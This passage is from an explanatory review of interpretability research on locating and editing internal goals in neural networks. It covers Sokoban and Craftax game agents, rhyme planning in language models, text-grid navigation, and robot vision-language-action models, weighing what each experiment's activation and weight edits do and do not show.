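The agent also forms plans in levels unlike any it trained on. Bush and colleagues gave it five or six boxes instead of four, and the probes still showed paths linking boxes to targets. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the agent changed its plan to go around it. When a wall disappeared and opened a better route, the agent changed its plan in three of the five examples they show. When they removed the agent from the board, the network still formed plans for the boxes, although nothing could push them. In some of these levels, the plans later faded.

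Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues tested the network on boards much larger than the 10×10 levels it was trained on. On a 40×40 level, the activations faded before the two halves of a path could meet. The team understood the mechanism well enough to fix this without retraining. They multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by a constant, and the agent solved the level. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but its appendix says that 1.2 solved the level and 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop, so 1.2 is probably right.

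These situations are new, but the goal is still to get the boxes onto the marked targets, whatever the size of the board or the position of the walls. The results are good evidence that the agent isn't following memorized routes, and they show that the planner works across many layouts, but they can't show that it works for a goal that training never rewarded.

### Writing in a false target

The closest anyone seems to have come to editing the target is with another probe from the 2024 study, which predicts which target the agent will fill next. Edits based on this probe had the intended effect in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% under the more generous count. Even when such an edit works, it only changes which existing target the agent fills next.

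*Searching for Goals*, which is mainly about a survival game, says, without giving a reason, that the Sokoban environment makes retargeting infeasible. One possible reason is that the task is the same in every level, so a separate record of the current task would not have helped the network. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the 2024 study from the research organization FAR.AI, lists changing such networks' goals as a longer-term aim.

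In the 2025 study, eight of the 96 channels were active mainly on targets, and some of these were also active on boxes or the agent. Disabling one of the eight changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels. A researcher could start by writing a target into these channels at an empty floor square and erasing a real target from them, while leaving the picture unchanged.

Sokoban would suit this test well. To push a box left, the agent has to stand on its right, so a false target on the other side of the box would require a different walk as well as a different push. The researcher could also choose walls that force a detour, and watch the plan form in the path channels. If a path grew backward from the false target, bent around the walls and met the box, and the agent then followed it, the planner would be taking its target from an internal state that a researcher can set.

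The edit could also fail for reasons unrelated to planning. The network feeds the picture into every layer in every round, which would keep restoring the real target. Also, the filters that start a path beside a target read the picture directly, while at least some of the target channels help stop paths from running past their targets. Editing only the target channels might therefore create a square where paths can end but not start.

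To get around this, the researcher might also have to edit the network's encoding of the picture, which is close to changing the board itself. That would raise the same objection as the cheese edits in the maze, because the agent would still have its old goal of filling targets.

A success would also involve a goal fairly similar to those in training. The network trained on 900,000 levels with targets in many different places, and its layers apply the same filters to every square. Training might well have rewarded a target on an ordinary floor square. The experiment would be a real case of goal injection, but a weak test of whether the network can plan for a goal it wasn't trained on.

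A researcher could translate some newer goals into target positions. For example, "line the boxes up along the wall" could become four false targets, even if no training level had that arrangement. A goal such as "push each box exactly twice" could not be expressed this way.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a similar limit in the maze network whose study led to the Sokoban research. That network can connect any two points in a maze, but the post calls the range of goals it can handle very limited. The Sokoban planner may likewise be flexible about where the boxes go but unable to pursue any other kind of goal.

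## What happened when researchers tried to redirect an agent with many goals?

The maze agent looks for cheese and the Sokoban agent fills targets, so neither had much need to switch between goals. Thomas Bush, first author of the Sokoban planning study, tried to redirect an agent that plays a game with dozens of goals. Bush describes the work in *Searching for Goals*, which also appeared on LessWrong as *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*. The result was largely negative. Bush found no internal goal to edit. Copying some retrained weights into the agent did change what it pursued, but that doesn't test whether the agent can plan for a goal it wasn't trained to pursue.

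### A game with dozens of goals

Craftax is a two-dimensional survival game that resembles Minecraft. The player gathers materials, crafts tools and fights monsters, and must eat, drink and sleep to stay alive. The game generates a new world of nine floors for each episode (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024, *Craftax*). The agent sees its inventory and the 9×11 grid of squares around it, and chooses among 43 actions.

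The agent earns a reward the first time in each episode that it completes an achievement, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. Easy achievements are worth 1 point and the hardest are worth 8. The paper's text gives the number of achievements as 65, but its full list has 67, and their rewards add up to the stated maximum of 226. Many achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, the agent needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron. Making that pickaxe requires wood, stone and a crafting table, and mining the stone requires a wooden pickaxe.

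Bush trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million parameters. It reads a buffer of past observations, which gives it some memory. Bush trained it for a billion steps, following a recipe from the code release *transformerXL_PPO_JAX*. The agent in that release outperformed those in the Craftax paper and reached the sewers, which none of those agents had done.

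John Wentworth's 2022 proposal, "retargeting the search", inspired the project. If a capable agent contains a general-purpose search process, a researcher might redirect the agent by changing the search's target. Craftax seemed likely to produce such a process because it has no single end goal, its prerequisites create natural subgoals, and many tasks use the same fighting, survival and navigation skills. One planner that accepted "iron" or "cow" as its target could be more efficient than a separate routine for each.

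But the game also reduces the need to plan, because it rewards most steps along the way. An agent gets a point for the wood, another for the table and another for the wooden pickaxe, so it can learn each step without looking ahead to the iron. Matthews and colleagues found that agents did no better with extra rewards for exploring, and suggest that the ordinary rewards already come often enough to learn from.

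### Looking for a goal in the activations

Bush first trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict the next achievement it would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were highly accurate, but so were baseline probes given only the raw observation.

An agent that has a wooden pickaxe and is standing next to stone will probably mine the stone, and anyone who sees the screen and the inventory can predict that. A probe on the activations could make the same prediction from information about the pickaxe and the stone, even if nothing in the network represented the goal "get stone". Without the baseline, the probe results would have looked like evidence that the network represented this kind of goal. In Sokoban, by contrast, the probes did far better than the baseline.

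Bush then used the probes' weights as steering vectors, but the agent did not pursue other goals. Bush concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals.

That conclusion is stronger than the probe results support. If the baseline is highly accurate, a probe has little room to beat it, even in an agent that does represent its goal. A better comparison would use only moments when the observation doesn't determine the agent's next step, such as when a cow and a tree are equally close and the agent needs both. The probes also predicted what the agent would do next, which may differ from what it was trying to do. For example, an agent heading for iron might first kill a zombie it meets on the way.

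The failure to steer the agent is more direct evidence because it concerns what the activations do. But Bush reports it in one sentence and doesn't give the layers or steering strengths used, so it's hard to know how thorough the attempt was.

### Transplanting weights

Bush's second approach was to change the agent's weights. It came from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned a language model on a task, such as judging whether a review is positive, and then copied the new values of about 0.01% of its weights into the original model. That was enough to recover more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. In symbols,

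θ_new = θ_old + m ⊙ (θ_tuned − θ_old),

where θ stands for the list of all weights, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and m is 1 for each weight to copy and 0 for the rest. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.26, its new value is 0.26 where m is 1 and 0.20 where m is 0.

Bush applied this to the Craftax agent in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the agent for 50 million steps on a different reward, such as one for killing cows and nothing else, with a heavy penalty on changes to the weights.
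2. Copy the weights that changed most into the original agent.
3. Run the edited agent for 1,000 episodes and measure how much of the new reward it earns.

Bush did this for twelve rewards: four for hunting cows, snails, zombies or skeletons; four for gathering coal, iron, stone or wood; two for making torches or arrows; and two for placing stone on water or lava. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the fine-tuned agent's 5 million weights into the original agent made it do as well as the fine-tuned one.

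The sets may be this small because Bush fine-tuned the agents with a penalty that favors making changes in as few places as possible. With AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, Panigrahi and colleagues found no small set that worked well until they added a similar penalty. So the result doesn't show that the original agent stored each goal in a separate small part of its network.

### Why this doesn't test an untrained goal

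Weight transplanting has the same weakness as retraining the agent directly. The copied weights came from an agent that had already trained for 50 million steps with rewards for the new goal, so they could contain memorized pairings for it. The transplant shows that a few weights are enough to produce the new behavior, but not whether that behavior involves planning.

Most of the goals weren't new to the original agent. Ten of the twelve match achievements that it had already earned points for. The other two, placing stone on water and on lava, help the agent get around, and the original game gave a point for the first stone placed anywhere. The main difference seems to be that the new reward encouraged repetition. The original game gave a point for only the first cow in an episode, whereas the new reward gave the agent a reason to keep hunting. Fine-tuning might have achieved this just by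 making cows more attractive.

Bush came closest to giving the agent an untrained goal by copying two sets of weights into it, averaging them where they overlapped. In most cases the agent pursued both goals, though no fine-tuning run had rewarded both together. This combination was new but easy, because the original game had rewarded both goals within the same episode, and an agent can pursue both by attacking any cow it sees and mining any coal it sees. A goal with a fixed order, such as killing a cow and only then placing stone on water, would be harder to produce by combining two tendencies.

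### Are these "goal weights"?

Bush repeated the fine-tuning five times for each reward, with different random worlds, and found that many of the weights that changed most were the same in all five runs. Five random sets of 25,000 weights would share, on average, 25,000 × 0.005⁴ weights, which is practically zero. Bush takes the overlap as evidence that at least some of these weights correspond to the goal.

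Another explanation, suggested by research on language models, is that reinforcement learning tends to change the same weights whatever the reward. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared two fine-tuning runs with different data, random seeds and training algorithms. Of the weights that changed in one run, 59.1% also changed in the other, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

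Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found a similar pattern in five models trained from one original with different methods and data. They attribute the pattern to the structure of the original network. When they rotated some of that network's weights in a way that left its outputs unchanged, the extra overlap disappeared. Neither study used game agents or Bush's penalty, so the tendency may be weaker in Craftax.

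Comparing the number of shared weights with chance is therefore too weak a test. A fairer test is whether runs with the same goal share more weights than runs with different goals. Bush's figures don't allow a direct comparison, because the same-goal figures are for weights common to all five runs, while the different-goal figures are for weights common to pairs of runs.

Similar goals changed more of the same weights. Hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, for example, had many changed weights in common. A general tendency to change certain weights wouldn't explain this pattern, which Panigrahi and colleagues also found among language tasks. But Bush points out that zombies and skeletons call for similar exploration, survival and combat. The shared weights could therefore store a skill, such as fighting, instead of a target that the agent uses to choose its actions.

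### Reflexes that lead through many steps

Bush thinks the agent relies at least partly on "retargetable goal-conditioned reflexes" and has no long-range reasoning that a researcher could redirect to a new goal. Such a reflex links a goal and a situation directly to an action, but it can generalize to new situations, unlike a row in a lookup table.

Bush compares these reflexes to "shards", an idea from Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes shards as influences on decisions that form through reward and become active in particular contexts. *Shard Theory* applies the same idea to artificial networks.

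Suppose the agent has a cow on its left and a tree on its right. One reflex adds 1 to the score for going left and another adds 2 to the score for going right, so the agent goes to the tree. If fine-tuning raises the cow reflex from 1 to 3, the agent goes to the cow without comparing two futures or acquiring a new target. Strengthening two reflexes at once would also make it pursue two goals, as it did after most of the double transplants.

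An agent may not need more than this to make a torch, even though it has to bring wood and coal to a crafting table. Each step changes what the agent observes, and the new observation can trigger the next step. An agent without wood goes to trees, one with wood and a pickaxe goes to coal, and one with both materials beside a table makes a torch.

Experiments on a smaller version of the game show that a network can learn these dependencies. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, 2026) studied the part of an agent that estimates future reward. They took 3,483 moments just before the agent mined a diamond and edited the observation to remove the diamond, the iron pickaxe needed to mine it, or both. In 95.6% of cases, the estimate was highest when both were present. If the network had only linked diamonds with reward, a diamond would have raised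 the estimate even without the pickaxe.

That agent had no memory, but it could use its inventory to judge its progress. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories between an early and a late scene from the same episode. In 89.1% of episodes, the late inventory lowered the agent's estimate of future reward in both scenes, as it should if fewer rewards are left. The researchers call this knowledge an implicit world model. But the network produces the estimate directly from the current observation, so the result doesn't show that the agent tries out possible futures before it acts. The estimate also guides training and doesn't itself choose the actions.

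### Where a goal could still be

Reflexes explain Bush's results well, but none of the experiments tested this explanation against planning. Bush considers whether the copied weights evaluate how good each action is for a particular goal, but thinks an immediate association is more likely. The main evidence for this is that the probes and steering vectors found no goal, though they could have missed one in several ways.

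The network might store its goal nonlinearly. Suppose two activations are each either +1 or −1, and the goal is "cow" when they match and "coal" when they differ. Together they determine the goal exactly, but a linear probe can't read it, because no straight line puts (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) on one side and (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) on the other. The average activations for the two goals are also identical, so subtracting them gives a steering vector of zero.

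The agent's goals also might not match Bush's four categories. It could be trying to find a safer area or get ready to go down a floor, and either goal could lead to many different next items.

A third possibility is that this agent, perhaps like the Sokoban agent, never needed a separate record of its goal. It received no input that switched its goal from, say, iron to cows, so its goals could be built into its weights, whether or not it plans.

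*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes a simpler setup for studying goals stored in weights. An agent in a 4×4 grid trains in short phases, with the main reward alternating between picking up a blue key and picking up a purple one. The agent's observations don't indicate which color currently gives more reward, so the difference has to be in the weights. By the end of most phases, its reward averaged 0.9 to 0.95 out of a maximum of about 1.

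The plan was to find the weights that differ between the two versions and edit them so that the agent would collect a yellow key, for example. The post doesn't report making that edit. If the edit worked without retraining, it would come much closer to giving the agent an untrained goal than Bush's transplants did. Collecting yellow keys still wouldn't be an entirely new goal, because the agent earned a reward of 0.1 for picking up any key of the wrong color. Walking to a key a few squares away also takes very little planning.

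## Do language models work toward a target that has been swapped inside them?

The Craftax agent could earn the same rewards in every episode, so it may never have needed a separate record of its current goal. A language model gets a new task with almost every prompt. To complete a rhyming couplet, for example, it needs a word that rhymes with the end of the first line, and a second line that leads to that word. In some models, researchers have found a representation of the rhyming word in the activations before the second line begins, and have replaced it with that of another word.

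### A last word chosen in advance

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It could write a line of verse without planning it and look for a rhyme only at the end. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the AI company's researchers set out to show that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't plan ahead, but found that it did.

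Researchers gave a language model the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out where "rabbit" came from, they used a second network that approximates parts of the model using *features*, which are units that each tend to be active for one recognizable concept. At the line break token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

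The researchers then edited these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The prompt stayed the same in both cases, so this is goal injection with a word as the target. Injecting "green" changed the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break.

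To test this beyond one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly sampled poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. A couplet about moonlight would hardly ever end in "rabbit" by chance, so the edit strongly affects the ending. It's less clear how often the model has a planned word to replace. The researchers found features for one in only about half the poems they investigated, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

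### A new last word or a new line?

The 70% figure is based only on the last word of each line, so a model could reach it by writing its usual line and changing just that word. In one published example, a verse about a bot named Claude, injecting "green" produced the line "who tried to be helpful and green", in which nothing earlier leads up to "green".

Other lines changed more. In a poem about moonlight, the model's normal second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In the carrot couplet, the most closely studied example, the "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which favored the word "like" in the middle of the line. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model used a transition that suited "habit". The target therefore influenced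 the words leading up to the ending as well as the ending itself, but the 70% figure doesn't distinguish lines that were rebuilt from lines where only the ending changed.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn this distinction into two conditions. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it doesn't need "Austin" to write "is", so this would be forward planning only.

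Backward planning is hard to test in verse because many different lines can lead to "green", so there is no single point where the text has to diverge. Grammar can provide one. Hanna and Ameisen had five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to choose "an" over the more common "a" before it writes the noun. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably chose the right article.

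Suppressing the features for the planned noun made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", raising those features to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely. The target does affect earlier text here, but only the word just before it.

### Steering 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for both kinds of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They used steering vectors, which are much cheaper than training a second network. To turn an "-ick" rhyme into an "-ain" rhyme, for example, they would average the activations at the end of many first lines with each sound and compute

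v = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines).

They added v to one token in one layer while the model read a new "-ick" line. To measure forward planning, they counted how often the second line ended in the new rhyme.

The researchers measured backward planning with a fill-in test. They took the finished second line, removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model supply the last word again without steering. If steering had made the line lead toward "-ain", the model should often choose an "-ain" word even without the first line to rhyme with. For a couplet about a house of reddish brick, Gemma 2 9B normally favored "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering, the ending became "sun and rain", and most readers would also guess "rain" after "enduring sun and".

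In most of the models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines ended in the natural one. The fill-in rates for steered and ordinary lines were also close. Maar and colleagues conclude that models with as few as a billion parameters plan their rhymes.

The fill-in test may not separate rhyme from topic. Lines that end in "-ight" are often about nights and lights, so the steering vector may carry that topic along with the sound. A line about darkness could then lead to "night" without any plan to rhyme.

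The target in these models also seems to be a sound more than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two of the strongest models toward either "night" or "light" after a first line ending in "tight". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. In contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku could be steered toward "green" even where it didn't fit the rhyme.

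The team got similar results with questions. When they steered a model from an answer such as "an eye" toward "a heart", its use of "a" and "an" shifted toward the article that fit the new answer in all 23 models. An experiment with Gemma 3 27B tested more clearly whether steering changed the target or only the next word. The model read that there had been 7 keys and that 4 were lost, and it normally completed "Now there" with "are 3". When the researchers steered it toward an answer of 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering it, it never answered "1". The steering vector must therefore have carried information about the number, not just the verb. This question was a favorable case, however. Across the test questions, steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 only 9% of the time, and never from 1 to 3.

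### Why another fill-in test failed

Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result for couplets. At the end of each first line, they weakened the features for that line's rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. Their larger models then ended the couplet on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas without steering they ended on the natural rhyme about 60% of the time.

The researchers next removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then had the model complete each while steering it toward the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about equally often from either line, although a line rebuilt for the new rhyme should have made it easier to reach. When the model completed the steered lines without further steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

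The procedure these models seem to follow explains the result. They begin the second line with little planning. When most of it is written, features that detect an approaching line ending become active, and the models retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

Both studies included Qwen models, so the difference probably lies in the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before the model filled in the last word, while Hanna and Ameisen left it in, so the original rhyme could outweigh a weak lead-up to the new one. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search for rhyme features also missed some, so their edit may have been incomplete.

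A model can also pass the first test with a very short lead-up to the rhyme, since "sun and" is enough to suggest "rain". In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two *attention heads*, parts of the network that copy information between tokens. These heads affected word choice mainly toward the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features in larger models that prepare short phrases such as "in the night". The two studies suggest that many models adjust the last few words to reach a rhyme, while few rewrite the whole line.

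### Where the model keeps the rhyme

The findings also differ on where steering works. Maar and colleagues could steer all 23 models at the last word of the first line. At the line break, where Anthropic's researchers had edited Haiku, steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Editing the last word means something different from editing the line break. The last word is the part of the prompt that sets the rhyme. If a researcher makes the activations for "brick" resemble those for "pain", the model may simply continue as if it had read "pain". The same objection applies to the cheese edits in the maze. A line break has no sound, so the model must have carried forward any information about the rhyme found there.

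Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied both sites in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained linear probes to predict the coming rhyme word. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the word clearly better than one at the first word of the new line, and the gap tended to grow with model size. These probe results suggested that all three families might be planning at the line break.

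Ma and Rui then used activation patching. They ran the model on two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear", copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". These are the rates for the largest model in each family when they patched every layer at one token:

| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
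|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word had a strong effect in that model's early layers. Around layer 30 this effect dropped and the line break's effect rose, peaking at 63% in layer 33. Five attention heads that copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break could produce most of the line break's effect on their own. In the other models, the information at the line break was readable but didn't measurably influence the rhyme, which came from the last word itself.

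The two studies' measurements mostly agree, even though one study calls planning universal and the other finds a causal planning site in only one model. Both could redirect most models at the last word, and both found that Gemma-3-27B also responds at the line break. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B, the other model that Maar and colleagues could steer there. Method explains little of the difference, because Ma and Rui repeated their test with steering vectors and got the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

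Maar and colleagues treat the rhyme stored at the last word as a plan, whereas Ma and Rui treat it as part of the prompt that the model refers back to. Finding an effect at the last word or at the line break doesn't settle whether the model works toward a rhyme. A model could look back at "brick" before every word of the next line and prepare carefully for a rhyme without ever storing a plan at the line break. Ma and Rui recorded only the final rhyme, and their prompts already included the first three words of the second line, so their results show where the information is but not how much of the line it shaped. Their results also come from only five pairs of prompts.

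*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes edits to small open models, made with features like those used on Haiku. Edits at the line break had no effect on the rhyme across 444 pairs and 8,640 lines. They almost always controlled the next token, but their influence faded before the end of the line. These models seem to choose the rhyme only when they write it. Larger models may plan more, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B, showed almost no effect at the line break.

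A newer method has found a planned rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic reports that, for the carrot couplet, these sentences show a plan to end in "rabbit". A companion network converts sentences like these back into activations. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, describes a causal test in which the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the text.

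Researchers might also be able to use this approach to encode an untrained goal, by describing it in words and letting the companion network produce the activations. That would depend on whether the companion network had learned to encode descriptions unlike those in its training.

### Moving the goal in a text grid

Navigation is closer to the maze experiments than writing a couplet is, because it can involve getting around walls. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids written as text, with one symbol per cell. On each turn the model reads the grid, reasons in writing and gives one move.

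The activations contain an approximate map of the grid. On 11×11 grids, a small nonlinear classifier identified about 76% of the cells from the activations just before the reasoning began, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The classifier's top prediction for the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

To test whether they could change the model's move, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept pairs in which no first move was right for both grids and the model chose correctly in each. They then copied activations from one run into the other at four places: all the grid's tokens, only the changed cells, the tokens just before the reasoning, and those just after it.

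Patching a single early, middle or late layer changed the model's move in 0 of 456 runs. Patching every layer at once, at either the grid's tokens or the token just before the move, always changed the move. In a control where the correct move was the same in both grids, patching left the move unchanged in all 144 runs, so the procedure hadn't just disrupted the model.

Patching every layer at the grid's tokens works, but it amounts to replacing the input rather than editing the goal. Suppose the prompt shows the goal in the top right and the other grid shows it in the top left. The model's later computation depends on the grid only through the activations at the grid's tokens. If a researcher overwrites all of those, in every layer, with activations from the other grid, each later token receives exactly what it would have received if the prompt had contained that grid. The model then moves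 toward the top left, which it could already do when the prompt showed the goal there.

Patching every layer at the token just before the move copies the finished decision, because the model computes its next word from the final activations at that token. The earlier edit instead supplies the input. Neither edit therefore tests whether the model can take a new internal goal and work out a move.

The single-layer failures are also hard to interpret. The model copies information from the grid's tokens to later tokens in many layers, so a patch in the middle of the network doesn't change what was copied in earlier layers. The tests also covered only three layers and might have missed one that mattered. Editing a block of neighboring layers would be a useful intermediate test, since it could change more copies of the goal without replacing all of the model's information about the grid.

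### Editing the written reasoning

The model's written reasoning may contain another copy of the target. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B in a 9×9 text grid with a key and a locked door. They cut off the model's reasoning at various points and forced it to choose a move immediately.

One experiment combined the grid from one decision with the reasoning from another. The model assigned an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that went with the substituted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made in that grid.

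In another, they added a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given less than a 70% probability to the move it would otherwise have made, it switched to the suggested one every time. Even when that probability was at least 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its choice only 9.6% of the time.

Editing activations had far less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited them at the last 12 or so tokens of the reasoning. A steering vector for a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of the same size. Replacing the activations at all of these tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer tested.

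This comparison favors adding text over editing activations. An added sentence changes the activations at its own tokens in every layer, and every later token can attend to it. The activation edits changed only a short window and left the earlier reasoning available. The window may also have been a poor place to look for the move. The researchers chose it because a classifier there could predict how settled the model's choice was, which is different from predicting the move itself.

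Adding a sentence that recommends "left" is also an action edit, made through the input. To test for planning with text, a researcher could instead add a sentence that places the goal in a different corner and check whether the model works out a route there. This would still be an ordinary change of instructions, not goal injection.

The study is named after the *belief-action gap*, a measure of how well the model's moves fit its apparent beliefs. Okcu and colleagues estimate the probability of each possible state from the model's activations, and infer how much the model values each state from its past moves. The gap is the expected value of the best move under those beliefs minus the expected value of the move the model made. Suppose they estimate an 80% chance that the agent is at a square where going right is worth 1 and going up is worth 0, and a 20% chance that it is at a square where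 these values are reversed. Going right then has an expected value of 0.8 and going up 0.2, so the gap is 0.6 if the model goes up.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise. Reasoning seems to bring the model's moves into line with its information without improving that information. These numbers are rough, because the inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, with four moves to choose from. But in three cases that don't depend on those values, the model correctly reported, when asked, that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen, yet it still chose to walk into the wall. An injected goal could likewise be present in the activations without determining the move.

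### How new were these targets?

None of these targets was clearly outside the model's training. Claude 3.5 Haiku had surely been trained on many lines ending in "green" and "rabbit", and "verdant green" is a stock phrase. GPT-OSS-20B had probably been trained on text mazes, and a goal in one square of a small grid is much like a goal in another. Nobody can thoroughly check whether a target was new to a language model, including the language models inside some robot models. The strongest candidate for a new goal is ending the second line with "green" when the first line has "grab it", which breaks the rhyme the prompt calls for, but even that combines familiar parts.

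Familiar targets also make it easier to reach the ending without planning. If the "rabbit" features raise the probability of words that often come before "rabbit", the model will tend to write a suitable line without comparing possible lines, much as if it were using a successor table. Haiku did represent two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before it began to write, but the edits don't show that it formed several possible lines and predicted how each would turn out.

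Goals learned in training can also compete with the one a researcher supplies. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some grids that had no door for it to open. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An injected goal would compete with both such associations and the goal still visible in the prompt.

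## Can a robot model be given a task it was never trained on by editing its activations?

A goal edit is easier to judge in a robot arm than in a rhyme, because we can check whether the arm put the right object in the right place. Researchers can make a simulated arm carry out a different task by editing the activations of the model that controls it, and in some scenes this works on every attempt. Most of these edits replace one trained task with another. One edit raised a model's success rate from 9% to 83% on combinations of steps that nobody had demonstrated, but it followed a schedule that supplied the order of the steps.

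### From an instruction to a movement

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and returns motor commands. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it on recordings of a robot doing tasks. The model learns to copy the recorded movements and receives no rewards, so a task is untrained if no recording demonstrates it.

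OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, generates each movement as a series of tokens, as a language model generates text. The models π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, have two parts. A vision-language network processes the images and the instruction, and a second network, the *action expert*, uses its output to produce a short sequence of movements.

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one arm. Three of its groups matter here, with ten tasks each:

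- **LIBERO-Goal** has one scene and many goals, such as putting the bowl on the stove or opening a drawer.
- **LIBERO-Object** asks the robot to put a particular grocery item in a basket.
- **LIBERO-Spatial** has two black bowls, and the instruction identifies one by its location. The robot has to put that bowl on a plate.

A goal edit can change what the robot does only if the model depends on its instruction, and often it doesn't. Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, ran π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial with no instruction, and it still completed 61 of 100 episodes. The layout of the scene was often enough to determine the task. For their experiments, they kept only scenes where the model mostly failed without an instruction, or where a new instruction reliably changed what it did.

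### Swapping one trained task for another

In one LIBERO-Spatial scene, the instruction asks for the bowl on the stove, and the other bowl is on a wooden cabinet. Perales Valdes and Garg left the instruction alone and edited the activations at the word "stove". They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into features. The edit had three steps, which they repeated each time the model chose new movements:

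1. Convert the activations at "stove" into features.
2. Set the features most specific to "stove" to zero, and set those most specific to "wooden cabinet" to their usual values for that phrase.
3. Convert the change back into activations and add it.

With this edit at the output of the first layer, the robot picked up the bowl on the cabinet and put it on the plate in 20 of 20 rollouts (complete attempts). The control edit also removed the "stove" features but switched on random features instead of the "cabinet" ones. None of those rollouts ended with the cabinet bowl on the plate, so the "cabinet" features mattered.

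The controls were less clear in a scene where the edit changed "cream cheese" to "soup". The robot delivered the soup in 19 of 20 rollouts, but editing random features produced the same result in up to 14 of 20. The robot could also be redirected without sparse autoencoders. A steering vector with twice the natural difference between the two words redirected it in 8 to 10 of 10 rollouts, while random vectors of the same size redirected it in none.

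Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, ran similar tests on OpenVLA in LIBERO-Goal. Applying a fixed steering vector at the instruction's tokens in layer 8 made the robot carry out the other task in 12 of 18 rollouts. With so few rollouts, the true rate could plausibly be between 44% and 84%. The robot did not switch tasks in any of the 158 rollouts that used either fixed vectors in layers 12 to 20 or patches made once, before the model began generating its movement.

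Activation patching shows why the choice of layer matters so much. In layer 8, replacing the activations at the instruction's tokens with those from another task moved the model's first action token 94% of the way toward that task's. From layer 16 onward, the same patch had little effect, because most of the information that determined the first action token had moved to the last token of the prompt.

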